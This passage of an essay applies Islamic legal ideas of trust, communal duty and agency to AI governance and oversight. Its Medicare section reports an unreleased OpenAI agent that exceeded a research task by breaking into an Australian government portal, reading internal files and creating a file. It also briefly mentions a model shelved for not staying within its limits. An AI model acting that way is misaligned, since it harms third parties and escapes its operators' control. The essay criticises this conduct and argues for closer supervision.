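It is harder to say who the people are. The promise in 24:55 is to believers, while the users of a large AI model belong to every religion and none. To argue that all of them should have a say, one needs Tabatabai's reading of 2:30, in which every human being is God's deputy. Even a wholly Muslim public would disagree on moral questions, and March considers this the main reason this kind of democracy may remain an ideal, since the theory presupposes a people united on what God wants. Someone who rejects the deputy reading can still accept Ibn Taymiyyah's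 simpler claim that those in authority are the people's agents, because it doesn't require the people to be God's deputies.

### Who entrusted the AI companies?

AbuTaleb and colleagues consider the concentration of AI in a few corporations and states a more fundamental problem than its environmental harm. A handful of mostly American firms train the largest models and supply the computing power. Most Muslims live in developing countries, which may become customers without any say in how the systems work. The models also work poorly in languages such as Arabic, Urdu and Malay, and their training data contains Western and often secular assumptions. AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslim-majority countries to invest in "digital sovereignty", meaning regional cloud networks, local computing clusters and models trained on data that respects orthodox Islamic commitments. They also propose a consortium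 of scholars, engineers and lawyers to set standards and audit systems.

Digital sovereignty would change who holds the power, but it wouldn't by itself make the new holders answerable. A government with its own computing cluster can watch its critics more easily than a foreign company could. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss a Muslim-majority country that must decide whether to allow facial recognition despite the risk of abuse. A minister who runs a national AI programme holds a public office, so 4:58 applies to him directly. If he gives the programme to a cousin when better candidates are available, he has done what Ibn Taymiyyah condemned.

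It is less clear whether private companies hold their power as a trust. No caliph or electorate appointed the head of an AI company. The founders raised money, hired engineers and sold a product, and customers who dislike it can usually stop paying. A critic may therefore argue that the texts on office concern governments, and that a company owes people only what any merchant owes them, such as honest descriptions, kept contracts and compensation for damage.

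The usual reply is the shepherd hadith, in which the Prophet holds a husband, a wife and a slave answerable as well as a ruler. IslamOnline's article on appointments and betrayal of trust, *تولية المناصب وخيانة الأمانة*, uses it this way. Drawing on the twentieth-century Egyptian preacher Muhammad al-Ghazali, the article calls the safekeeping of deposits the lowest form of amanah and extends the word to every responsibility a person is given.

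A better reply is that Ibn Taymiyyah himself explained a ruler's duties by comparing rulers to guardians, endowment administrators and business agents, all of whom can be private people. He took the standard from private life and applied it to government, so it would be strange to say that it binds only governments. AbuTaleb and colleagues think developers of generative AI are in a position comparable to a physician's, which is another private role. Classical writers on medical ethics held that patients entrust their well-being to the physician, who is liable for foreseeable harm.

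But somebody gave each of these trustees something to look after. A father left the guardian his child's property, and a patient came to the physician. A company that writes its own software with investors' money holds the money in trust, but not obviously the software. The reply works where people have handed something over to the company. A hospital that lets a model sort its emergency patients has entrusted the company with part of its work, and a user who describes her marriage to a chatbot has entrusted the company with a secret. In both cases the company should meet the standard for an orphan's guardian and do what is best for the patient or user, which is far more than the terms of service usually promise.

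People who never used the product are the hardest case. A translator who loses her work to a model never gave the company anything, and neither did the victim of a cyberattack carried out with it. They are not much like a flock either. A writer can base the duty to them on capacity instead. In *al-Hisba*, his treatise on public morals, Ibn Taymiyyah says that people in authority have duties that others lack, because obligation depends on ability. He was discussing the duty to command right and forbid wrong, and by ability he meant official power, so applying his argument to AI developers extends it. The extension seems reasonable if only the developer can examine a model before its release for harm to these people.

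None of this shows that the companies met the first condition in the Abu Dharr hadith, which is to take power rightfully. In another hadith, which both al-Bukhari and Muslim include, the Prophet tells a Companion not to ask for command, because a person who gets it by asking is left to manage it alone. AI companies have actively sought their power. In their defence, they could cite Joseph, who in 12:55 asks the king of Egypt to put him in charge of the storehouses because he is a knowledgeable guardian. Commentators have generally excused Joseph on the ground that nobody else was fit to save the country from famine. Safety-minded founders often say something similar about themselves, but Joseph asked a king who could have refused him.

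### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A careful developer can defend continuing to build AI by arguing that if it stops alone, less careful developers will take the lead. This might be true, and it resembles Ibn Taymiyyah's advice to accept the best person available. But he was advising a ruler who chooses between other people. A company that judges itself the best available holder of its own power is both the candidate and the one choosing, and its competitors can make the same claim about themselves.

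In 17:34, right after discussing the orphan's property, God also tells people to keep their commitments and says that they will be asked about them. In Islamic law a creditor can cancel a debt but the debtor can't. If the pledge to pause was a commitment to the public, Anthropic was the debtor and could not release itself. The company could answer that it had only ever published a policy, which it revised openly. That answer protects it from the charge of deceit, but it also means that people who relied on the pledge had a weaker commitment than they thought.

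In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

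Classical writers would have recognised the idea, since al-Mawardi told rulers to inspect their delegates' work in person. An evaluator on the premises can see failed tests that never reach a published report. The value of the pledge depends on who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they may tell the public what they find. Witnesses give an orphan little protection if the guardian hires them and can fire them for talking, and the same applies to evaluators.

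The White House accord followed on 29 September, when President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

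The accord weakens the objection that nobody entrusted these companies with anything, because they have now publicly accepted certain duties. But it meets only half of the standard set by AbuTaleb and colleagues, which combines responsibility before God with liability that a court can enforce. The history of Ibn Taymiyyah's own treatise shows the risk of relying on responsibility before God alone. He probably wrote it under the Mamluk sultan al-Nasir Muhammad, whose reign was full of bribery and the sale of offices. Bori points out that nobody knows whether anyone at the sultan's court read it, but she thinks that if they did, it must have had almost no effect on his policies.

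Al-Mawardi discussed a situation similar to the one the accord addresses. In his day, military leaders seized provinces that the caliph could not take back. He held that the caliph could then appoint such a leader governor, on condition that he upheld the law and collected only lawful taxes. The appointment subjected a usurper to some rules, but it also gave him a title he had not earned. A government that licenses AI companies would make a similar bargain, but could at least withdraw the licence. The accord offers the companies respectability on easier terms, because nobody can enforce the conditions they agreed to.

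Mawdudi's theory would go further than al-Mawardi's bargain by requiring that the public be able to remove people who lose its confidence. The accord and the evaluator pledges don't provide a way to do this. Users in Jakarta or Lagos lack the power that voters have to replace a president and that shareholders sometimes have to replace a chief executive.

Companies do sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. A trustee ought to act this way, and critics of the industry should say so. Still, OpenAI itself ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision, and the public found out from a newspaper.

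On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Ibn Taymiyyah's tests apply directly, because this is an appointment to public office. A Muslim who applied them would ask Trump whether he could have found anyone better suited to the post. She would also ask whether Clayton understands AI well enough to contradict the companies that build it, and whether he will report findings that embarrass the president who appointed him.

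## AI risk as a duty of the whole community

Finding out whether AI systems are safe takes many people with different skills, most of whom hold no public office. Muslim jurists classify necessary work that God has not assigned to anyone in particular as *fard kifaya*, a duty on the community that lapses for the rest once enough people perform it. A *fard ayn*, such as prayer or fasting, is a duty that each person must perform.

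### When the duty lapses

Zulfiqar (2020), in *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law*, translates the term literally as "sufficiency obligation". Jurists usually say that if some people perform the duty, the others no longer have to, and if nobody performs it, everyone sins. Nearly all of them derived the idea from verses about fighting, such as 9:122, where God says the believers should not all go out to battle, because some should stay behind to study religion.

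Al-Shafi'i (died 820), the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, gave one of the earliest surviving accounts of communal duty in his *Risala*. He wrote that if enough men go out to defend the community, those who stay at home have not sinned, but if nobody goes, he feared that no able man would escape sin. He said much the same about funerals, where somebody has to pray over a dead Muslim and bury him but the whole town need not come.

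Jurists disagreed about whom a communal duty initially binds. According to *Fard Kifayah* (Wahb, 2021), most legal theorists held that it binds every mukallaf (legally responsible person), since God will hold everyone accountable if it goes undone. Others held that it binds only some people, since the work of some is enough. On the majority view, no mukallaf can excuse herself by claiming that the duty was never hers.

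She needs only a strong probability, not certainty, that others are doing the work. But she may still be responsible for a need she has never heard of if she could have asked.

Jurists such as al-Qarafi (died 1285) also distinguished duties that are complete once someone performs them, such as pulling a drowning man out of a river, from duties that people must keep performing, such as teaching. Testing AI systems is closer to teaching, because a developer may change a model after someone has tested it.

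### A town full of jurists

Al-Ghazali complained in the *Revival* that students were crowding into law, especially legal disputation, while many towns had no Muslim physician. Non-Muslim doctors could treat patients, but jurists would not accept their word on medical questions in religious law, such as whether a patient was too ill to fast. Al-Ghazali said students preferred law because, unlike medicine, it led to judgeships and the management of endowments and orphans' money.

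AI has a similar problem, because a graduate who understands how models work can usually earn more by building products than by testing them for a regulator. Jurists also held that people should generally prefer a communal duty that nobody has fulfilled to one that others have covered. By that rule, an engineer choosing between another chatbot company and an understaffed testing laboratory should join the laboratory.

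The Andalusian jurist al-Shatibi (died 1388) argued in *al-Muwafaqat* that people who are able to carry out a communal duty must do so, and everyone else must put able people in place and, if necessary, make them do the work. He thought teachers should watch what each child is good at and train him for it. Some pupils will go further than others, but each should stop at a point where he is useful to the community. By this reasoning, a baker who, like most people, cannot test neural networks still has a duty to help the community find, train and pay people who can.

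### Which tasks, and which community

Few writers apply fard kifaya to AI by name. IslamiCity reports that a keynote speaker urged imams and scholars to learn the basics of AI, present it as a communal obligation and issue guidance on it. AbuTaleb and colleagues use the term in a rule about priorities and call their wider project "a collective responsibility". Their proposed consortium would set standards, audit systems and argue for its positions with governments. The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) calls for an "AI Fatwa Council" of scholars, technologists and ethicists to give authoritative guidance.

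Both bodies would bring together people who now rarely work together. The consortium is the more useful proposal, because auditing requires people who can examine a system as well as rule on it. Al-Ghazali's complaint would apply to the Fatwa Council if it produced no testers and only added to the 33 papers that the jurists in Doha received.

Taj al-Din al-Subki (died 1370) defined a fard kifaya as an important and essential task, religious or worldly, that God wants done without naming who should do it. Wahb suggests that fighting the Covid-19 pandemic qualified because it protected human life. Three kinds of work on AI could reasonably qualify too.

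Independent evaluation of AI systems has the strongest claim to be a duty of the whole community. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs to know how often the system is wrong, and that evidence should not come only from the company selling it.

Safety research, such as work on how to keep very capable systems under human control, is harder to judge because experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. The jurist Ibn Daqiq al-Id (died 1302) described a fard kifaya as an act meant to secure a benefit or prevent a harm. Work to prevent a credible danger to many lives would seem to meet that description even if nobody can say exactly how probable the danger is, but jurists would have to rely on engineers to judge whether it is credible.

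Muslim communities also need people who know both religious law and the technology. The National warns that facial recognition is likely to misidentify women who wear the hijab, and that Islamic financial institutions can struggle to use credit-scoring models based on lending at interest. An evaluator who knows little about Islam might never test for either problem, just as a non-Muslim doctor could treat a town's patients but could not settle the questions jurists cared about.

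The jurists never defined the "community" that must do all this, but they usually thought of it as local. Shafi'i scholars, for example, discussed how far people should have to travel to reach a judge or a mufti, a scholar who gives legal opinions. Some theorists held that if the people nearby fail, the duty extends to everyone who knows of the need and can meet it, wherever they live.

For AI, the people "nearby" are arguably those who have access to the system. An engineer at the San Francisco company developing a dangerous model is closer to it than a scholar in Cairo, and so is a regulator who can demand the test results. This stretches the jurists' idea of distance, but they cared about distance because some people can help sooner than others, and that reason applies here too.

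A state is the most practical community for most of this work. Zulfiqar finds that jurists gave the ruler a central role in administering communal duties, including deciding how many fighters were enough. A modern government can likewise decide how many evaluators it needs and pay them. Where Muslims have no government of their own, they can still organise. In the fifteenth century, Ibn al-Humam told Muslims living under Christian rule in Cordoba and Valencia to appoint a judge as best they could. AbuTaleb and colleagues could cite this as a precedent for their consortium, although Wahb stresses that such arrangements should not replace the law of the land.

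It is less clear that the duty binds all humanity. *Islamic Law, Collective Obligations and Pursuing a Just Global Order* proposes communal obligations as a framework for worldwide problems such as poverty and inequality, and the framework could also cover AI. But the jurists were writing for Muslims, and a non-Muslim engineer has no reason to accept that she sins under their rule. Her work can still help meet the need, because if she finds a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, no Muslim has to find it again.

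### Whether communal duties come first

AbuTaleb and colleagues write that communal obligations "generally outweigh individual ones" when resources are limited. Their best classical support comes from al-Ghazali's teacher al-Juwayni (died 1085), who argued that neglecting an individual duty harms only the person who neglects it, while neglecting a communal duty harms everyone. Al-Juwayni's father and Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini reportedly agreed.

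Wahb, whose article the Yaqeen Institute also published, reports that most legal theorists ranked individual duties above communal ones. Zulfiqar likewise finds that jurists generally put individual duties first, though they allowed exceptions. As a summary of classical law, the sentence by AbuTaleb and colleagues therefore presents a minority view as the general rule.

A well-known hadith illustrates the majority's view. A man asked the Prophet for permission to join a military campaign, and the Prophet asked whether his parents were alive. When the man said yes, the Prophet told him to strive in looking after them. Jurists concluded that a son needs his parents' permission to fight when fighting is only a communal duty. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is her sick mother's only carer should not leave her to join a safety institute abroad if others could take the post.

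Ibn Abd al-Salam (died 1262), a jurist whom AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite, held that someone should save a drowning person before praying, because the prayer can be made up afterwards. But if the rescuer is the only one there, the rescue has become an individual duty, so the case doesn't show that communal duties in general come before individual ones.

The rule works better for institutions, and AbuTaleb and colleagues mostly apply it to them. Their example is a school that can afford either AI tutoring or software for preserving Arabic. No individual duty competes for that money, and the school can sensibly ask which choice would meet a more urgent public need. Wahb thinks the classical dispute was partly about how much weight to give a public cause, not about ranking one act of worship above another.

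### Twenty evaluators needed, five at work

Suppose a country's hospitals want to buy many AI systems this year. Its health ministry works out that testing them all will take 20 qualified evaluators, and it has 5. Another 8 people in the country are qualified but have other jobs, and one of them is the engineer with the sick mother.

The duty has not lapsed, because 5 evaluators are not enough. There are fewer qualified people than vacancies, so the 7 who are free can't leave the work to one another, and each is now individually obliged to take a post. If all 7 accept, the country will have 12 evaluators and will need to train 8 more.

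| Who | What they must do | When they have done enough |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 evaluators | Keep testing and report the shortage | They are already doing their part |
| The 7 qualified people who are free | Take the job, each individually | When they start work, or when others fill the posts |
| The engineer with the sick mother | Care for her mother, and advise the others if she has time | She is bound like the 7 if someone else can provide the care |
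| Students with the right ability | Make sure that 8 of them train | When it is very probable that 8 will finish |
| The ministry, universities and employers | Create posts, teach courses and release staff | When 20 evaluators are at work |
| Everyone else who knows or could find out | Support the work with taxes, donations or public pressure | When they have done what they can, or have good reason to think that others have |

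The students ask whether someone who starts training for work the community needs may drop out. Some jurists thought that starting a communal duty makes finishing it an individual one, but Wahb says that scholars left this to be decided case by case. The eight students would be of little use to the ministry if they couldn't pay their fees. Wahb suggests that if a student must stay, the community may owe her help to finish.

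Training more evaluators takes years, and the hospitals want the systems now. If the work divides evenly, 5 evaluators can test about a quarter of the systems, so the ministry could allow that quarter and delay the rest. Whether the country has enough evaluators therefore depends partly on how much AI it chooses to use. Waiting could harm patients, since one of the delayed systems might have caught cancers that doctors missed. But if the ministry lets the hospitals use all the systems anyway, patients bear the risk of a shortage they did not cause.

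The ministry also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Al-Mawardi (died 1058) held that the duty to seek religious knowledge applies to an impious scholar too, but that his learning does not relieve anyone else of it, because people should reject his fatwas. An evaluator who may publish only what the company approves is in a similar position. If 2 of the country's 5 evaluators work on those terms, arguably only the other 3 count.

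Software might also change the number of people needed. Al-Shirazi (died 1083) asked whether humans would still have to perform a communal duty if angels or jinn had already done it. The question had some basis in Islamic tradition, in which angels are said to have washed the body of Hanzala, a Companion who died in battle. Engineers already use some AI systems to look for faults in others. If the aim is to protect patients, as Ibn Daqiq al-Id's definition suggests, a program that reliably finds faults could reduce the number to below 20, though somebody would have to establish that it is reliable.

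### When everyone waits

When a duty falls on everyone, each person may wait for somebody else to act. John Darley, one of the psychologists behind the seminary experiment, had studied this earlier with Bibb Latané in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. A Muslim who learns that AI safety is a duty on the whole community may likewise leave it to others.

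The main classical remedy makes a communal duty individual for the only person able to perform it. Al-Nawawi wrote that forbidding wrong, normally a communal duty, becomes individual for someone who alone knows of the wrong or alone can stop it. Suppose only one engineer has seen that a medical system failed a safety test and that her manager deleted the result. She has to report it, because she can't leave it to anyone else.

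If a colleague has also seen the result, the two share the duty again, and each may assume that the other has reported it. Under the rule about probability, neither is excused without good reason to think that the other has done so, and the easiest way to find out is to ask.

This remedy is much weaker when thousands of people could help and none of them is the last one available, as with most safety research. Jurists also held that a man whom the ruler called up for war could no longer leave the fighting to others. A government could do something similar by recruiting named people for its evaluation teams. A Muslim consortium could not compel anyone, but it could keep a register of people with the right skills and write to each of them when a post is empty, so that they could hardly say they didn't know. Ibn Hajar al-Haytami (died 1566) held that it is better to perform a duty while it is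 communal than after it has become individual, which gives people a reason to act even before they are called.

People can also abuse the idea of an individual emergency. *The Modern Transformation of the Duty to Fight* (2020) explains that when enemies besiege a town, every resident must help defend it until the enemies leave. This duty depends on the residents being close and the danger being immediate. In the 1980s the Palestinian preacher Abdullah Azzam argued that the war in Afghanistan had made fighting an individual duty for Muslims around the world, so they no longer needed their parents' permission. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone could use the same reasoning to justify an attack on a data centre. The classical rule doesn't support this, because a forecast that AI will become dangerous in a few years isn't as immediate as a siege, and a person who takes the forecast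 seriously can still train as an evaluator, pay for someone else's training or press the government to act.

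## Which tasks may be delegated to AI, and who answers for them

Professional testers of AI systems will want software to do part of the testing, and many judges, nurses and shopkeepers would like similar help. None of them can delegate their accountability, since no soul bears another's burden. Whether they may delegate the work is a separate question, on which Muslim jurists had detailed views long before computers, because people have always sent others to act for them.

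### Sheep, alms and hunting dogs

Most business can go through an agent. In 18:19 the young men who have slept for centuries in a cave send one of them to town with silver to buy food, and jurists cite the verse as proof that agency is lawful. They also cite a report about Urwah al-Bariqi, to whom the Prophet gave a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwah bought two, sold one for a dinar, and came back with the other sheep and a dinar. Nobody had told him to sell anything, but the Prophet prayed for blessing on his trade. Hanafi and Maliki jurists concluded that an unauthorised sale stands if the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, approves it afterwards.

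The agent holds the principal's goods as a trust. If a thief takes them, the agent owes nothing unless he was careless or went beyond his instructions.

A Muslim can also pay the obligatory alms through someone else, and many jurists think the giver need only form the intention when he hands over the money. A delegated act can still count as the giver's when it turns out in a way he never wanted. In a report in al-Bukhari's collection, a man named Yazid left some dinars with someone at the mosque to be given as charity, and Yazid's son Ma'n came and took them. Yazid protested that he had not meant the money for him, but the Prophet ruled that Yazid would have what he intended and Ma'n could keep what he had taken.

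A proxy can sometimes perform even the pilgrimage to Mecca. A woman told the Prophet that her father was too old to sit upright on a camel. She asked whether she could perform the pilgrimage for him, and he said yes. Most jurists outside the Maliki school accept this for people who are permanently unable to go. A healthy person can't send a proxy to perform the pilgrimage he owes.

In all these cases the delegate is a human being. An AI system can't be an agent in this legal sense, because jurists require an agent to be of sound mind, though Hanafis accept a child who understands buying and selling. A better precedent for AI is the hunting animal in 5:4, where God permits believers to eat what their trained animals catch. A dog is not a mukallaf, but the law treats its kill as the hunter's own lawful act, even when the dog kills the deer out of the hunter's sight.

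The conditions for eating what a hunting dog catches are strict, and several come from the Prophet's answers to Adi ibn Hatim, a Companion who hunted with dogs. The hunter must send the dog himself and say God's name as he sends it. He should leave the catch if the dog has eaten from it, because the dog may have hunted for itself, or if strange dogs have joined in, since he said God's name only over his own. Jurists added that a trained dog goes when sent and stops when called, and many wanted to see this several times before they trusted the dog. Most allowed the meat even if the dog took a different deer from the one the hunter had in mind, though Malik did not.

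So Islamic law does not forbid people to release something that acts out of their reach and partly on its own. But the hunting precedent covers only animals that belong to nobody, such as deer in open country, which the hunter was already free to take. It gives him no rights over animals that belong to someone else, such as his neighbour's sheep.

### Why nobody can pray for anyone else

Al-Shatibi explained in *al-Muwafaqat* why some acts cannot be done by proxy. In ordinary dealings, he argued, a person can receive the benefit whoever does the work, as when a friend buys bread for him. But the purpose of prayer is for the worshipper to humble himself before God and turn to Him with his heart, and he has not done this if somebody else prays in his place. Al-Shatibi added that if people could pray by proxy, they could also believe, be patient and give thanks by proxy, which he considered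 absurd.

His test applies beyond worship. He also ruled out delegating acts such as eating, which benefit only the person who does them, and punishments, since flogging a volunteer would not deter the thief. Reports about pilgrimage and fasting on another's behalf posed a problem for his principle. He replied that a few reports could not overturn a principle supported by so many verses, though not every jurist would accept this.

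For AI the useful part is the question he asked about each act, namely whether its point survives if someone else performs it.

### The caliph who delegates

Al-Mawardi listed ten duties of a caliph in his treatise on government. The last is to oversee affairs in person rather than delegate them to make time for pleasure or even worship, because a trustworthy man may betray and a sincere adviser may deceive. He cited Qur'an 38:26, observing that God told David to judge and did not let him leave this to others. He then quoted the shepherd hadith to extend the duty from caliphs to everyone in charge of others.

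He still allowed the caliph to delegate to a vizier with full powers, who decides matters on his own judgment, but he gave each man a duty. The vizier must tell the caliph what he has decided and carried out, and the caliph must examine it, approving what is right and correcting what is not.

The caliph can therefore delegate his work, but he still has to answer for it. A human vizier also answers to God for his own conduct, so delegating to him adds a second accountable person. Software can't share accountability in this way, and it lacks the fear of God and of dismissal that kept viziers honest. Some of al-Mawardi's reasons for watching officials don't apply to software, since it doesn't take bribes or appoint relatives. But it may still do something other than what the person delegating to it wanted, and she has more need to watch it because nobody else will answer for what it does.

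### Prayers, contracts and rulings

A few AI tasks are like prayer in that a person must do them personally. A chatbot can't repent for someone or learn for a student. A sermon is a mixed case. AbuTaleb and colleagues object to a preacher who passes off ChatGPT's text as his own scholarship, because authorship in Islamic ethics includes the author's effort and intention. The congregation may still learn something from the text, so the preacher's fault is mostly in pretending he wrote it.

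Many more tasks resemble a contract, in that people want the result and don't much mind who produces it. Examples include booking appointments, translating a manual, finding bugs and buying office paper. People may delegate these tasks to AI, but they must still answer for the result because accountability cannot be transferred. If a shop owner's software orders nine thousand envelopes, the owner is responsible to the supplier for that order and can't blame the software.

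Rulings are harder to delegate because the parties care who decides, as well as whether the result is good. Jurists let a judge appoint a deputy if the terms of his own appointment allow it, but the deputy must have a judge's qualifications, so software could not serve. It could supply evidence, and a court could impose much the same conditions on an AI system's output as jurists did on DNA tests when they accepted them in support of the established proofs of paternity. Ahmad describes those conditions, which include government-authorised laboratories, several independent analyses and limits on who may ask for a test.

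AbuTaleb and colleagues make a similar distinction for fatwas. Even a child can transmit a settled ruling by reading it from a book, but applying the law to someone's circumstances takes a qualified jurist. This distinction helps assess the case of the man who lets software choose which patients receive transplants and promises to answer to God for it. If doctors have fixed the criteria and the software only adds up the points, it transmits their ruling. If the software has found its own criteria in old records, patients are subject to a ruling that no judge has made, and his willingness to answer for it doesn't change that. The objection, however, rests on what he owes the patients, not on the rule that accountability can't be transferred.

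### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem of unforeseeable harm its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that with a conventional machine, somebody normally has the knowledge and control that blame requires. If the operator followed the manual, people hold the manufacturer responsible, because it specified how the machine behaves. A machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so in some cases neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted what it did. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't cover.

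Calling the developer a trustee does not give her knowledge she lacked. According to Qur'an 2:286, God burdens no soul beyond its capacity, and according to a well-known hadith, a judge earns two rewards for a correct ruling and one for an honest mistake. A Muslim writer who uses the trust to blame developers for every harm is harsher than the tradition, which allows that some harms are nobody's sin.

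But people want a responsible person to pay compensation as well as bear guilt. Quran 4:92 requires a believer who kills another by accident to pay the family blood money and make expiation, although he is not a murderer. The treatment of craftsmen is an even better precedent. A tailor or dyer who took in a customer's cloth was originally treated as a trustee and owed nothing if it was lost through no fault of his own. Ali, the fourth caliph, reportedly made craftsmen pay anyway, saying that nothing else would set people right. Al-Shatibi explained the reasoning in *al-I'tisam*. Customers can't do without craftsmen and can't see into the workshop, so if craftsmen paid only for proven carelessness, many would be careless and claim bad luck. Every part of that argument applies to an AI company, except that the people its system harms may never have entrusted anything to it.

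People also want an explanation. If a thief takes a deposit, the person holding it owes no compensation, but the owner can demand that she swear to how it happened. The trust argument therefore closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap, because it settles who must explain and gives good grounds for deciding who must pay. It leaves the question of blame unanswered, except where people had reason to watch the machine and didn't.

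### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was harmless. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It got the server to carry out its instructions,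 read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. In an email to Services Australia, it said the same about credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

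| Trustee | What they held | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | The decision to run agents without the usual safeguards | That an agent under pressure to find an answer might go beyond its task |
| The staff running the test | The agent's task, its internet access and its logs | That it was trying to get into non-public systems, if they had monitored it live |
| OpenAI's security team | The results of the later review | The breach itself, by 12 August |
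| Services Australia | The portal and its files | The flaw, by testing for it, and the breach, from 10 September |
| Australian ministers | The law on reporting | That AI companies reported such breaches only if they chose to |

The responsibility gap would be a rather weak excuse for the break-in, even though probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that this agent would attack this portal. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misuse the internet, and that it told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. If OpenAI could do this by October, it could very likely have done some of it in June, and such an alarm is meant to catch events like the failed attempt on the Institute.

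The gap does not excuse the delay, because people knew about the breach from 12 August. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary committee in Sydney two reasons for it. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts, and they had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

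Classical jurists held that if the wind blows a neighbour's garment into someone's house, it becomes a trust in the householder's hands although nobody gave it to them. The householder must promptly return it or tell the owner, and becomes liable for it if they delay when they could have acted. OpenAI was in a closely similar position when it held another party's files and knew of a security hole in that party's server, but its position was worse than the householder's because its own agent had fetched them.

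Kwon's first reason also shows the kind of failure that worried al-Mawardi, who says a vizier must report his actions to the person who answers for them. If the security team told OpenAI's leaders in August, the leaders share the blame for the month that followed. If it did not, they had failed to make sure such news reached them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' stories, says that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman about a week before the email. If Altman already knew, he could easily have mentioned it then.

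Services Australia was also a trustee. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and he advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sound, though awkward coming from him. When a camel belonging to the Companion al-Bara ibn Azib got into a garden, the Prophet ruled that garden owners should guard their gardens by day and that livestock owners answer for damage their animals do at night. Both sides have duties, and a poor fence doesn't excuse an owner whose camel was loose at night. AbuTaleb and colleagues would add that OpenAI has less excuse than al-Bara, because it designed its AI and he didn't design his camel.

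The government's later review recommended a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the proposal, responsibility depends on the precautions people took rather than on whether they foresaw the particular harm, and the trust argument reaches roughly the same conclusion.

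### Approval at machine speed

Many organisations respond to such worries by having a person approve what the system does. The clerk who receives four hundred recommendations an hour has nine seconds for each. An AI agent may take many steps in that time, and OpenAI's review of past runs covered billions of them. No workforce could properly consider each step before approving it.

Approval of this kind does not satisfy al-Mawardi's rule. A caliph who sealed every document unread would in effect have delegated every decision, though he appeared to make them himself. Such approval would also mislead others, since a patient or a court would reasonably take it as evidence that somebody had considered the case. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency of readers to stop judging fluent output critically, and a clerk in a hurry is especially prone to it.

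Al-Mawardi asked the caliph to examine the vizier's acts and correct what was wrong, not to approve each one beforehand. Likewise, the hunter doesn't approve the dog's every step, but he trains it, checks repeatedly that it stops when called, chooses where to release it and looks at what it brings back. An overseer of AI agents can do all of this at human speed. She can limit which systems an agent may reach, read a sample of its logs carefully, and reserve for herself the decision on the few irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending a large payment, with enough time to refuse.

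Some of the monitoring of AI agents will have to be delegated to other software, as OpenAI already does. Information Age reports that the company is using its own models and about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. This is compatible with the trust argument, provided that somebody has tested the monitoring software and that a person with the power to stop the agents responds when it raises an alarm.

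If a person must answer for a delegate, and must supervise it to answer honestly, she may release only as many agents, with only as much freedom, as she can supervise. This is a limit on autonomy, but not the ban that some writers want. A company that can't afford to watch ten thousand agents should run fewer of them, even if all its executives are willing to take the blame.

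## Whether an artificial being could hold the trust

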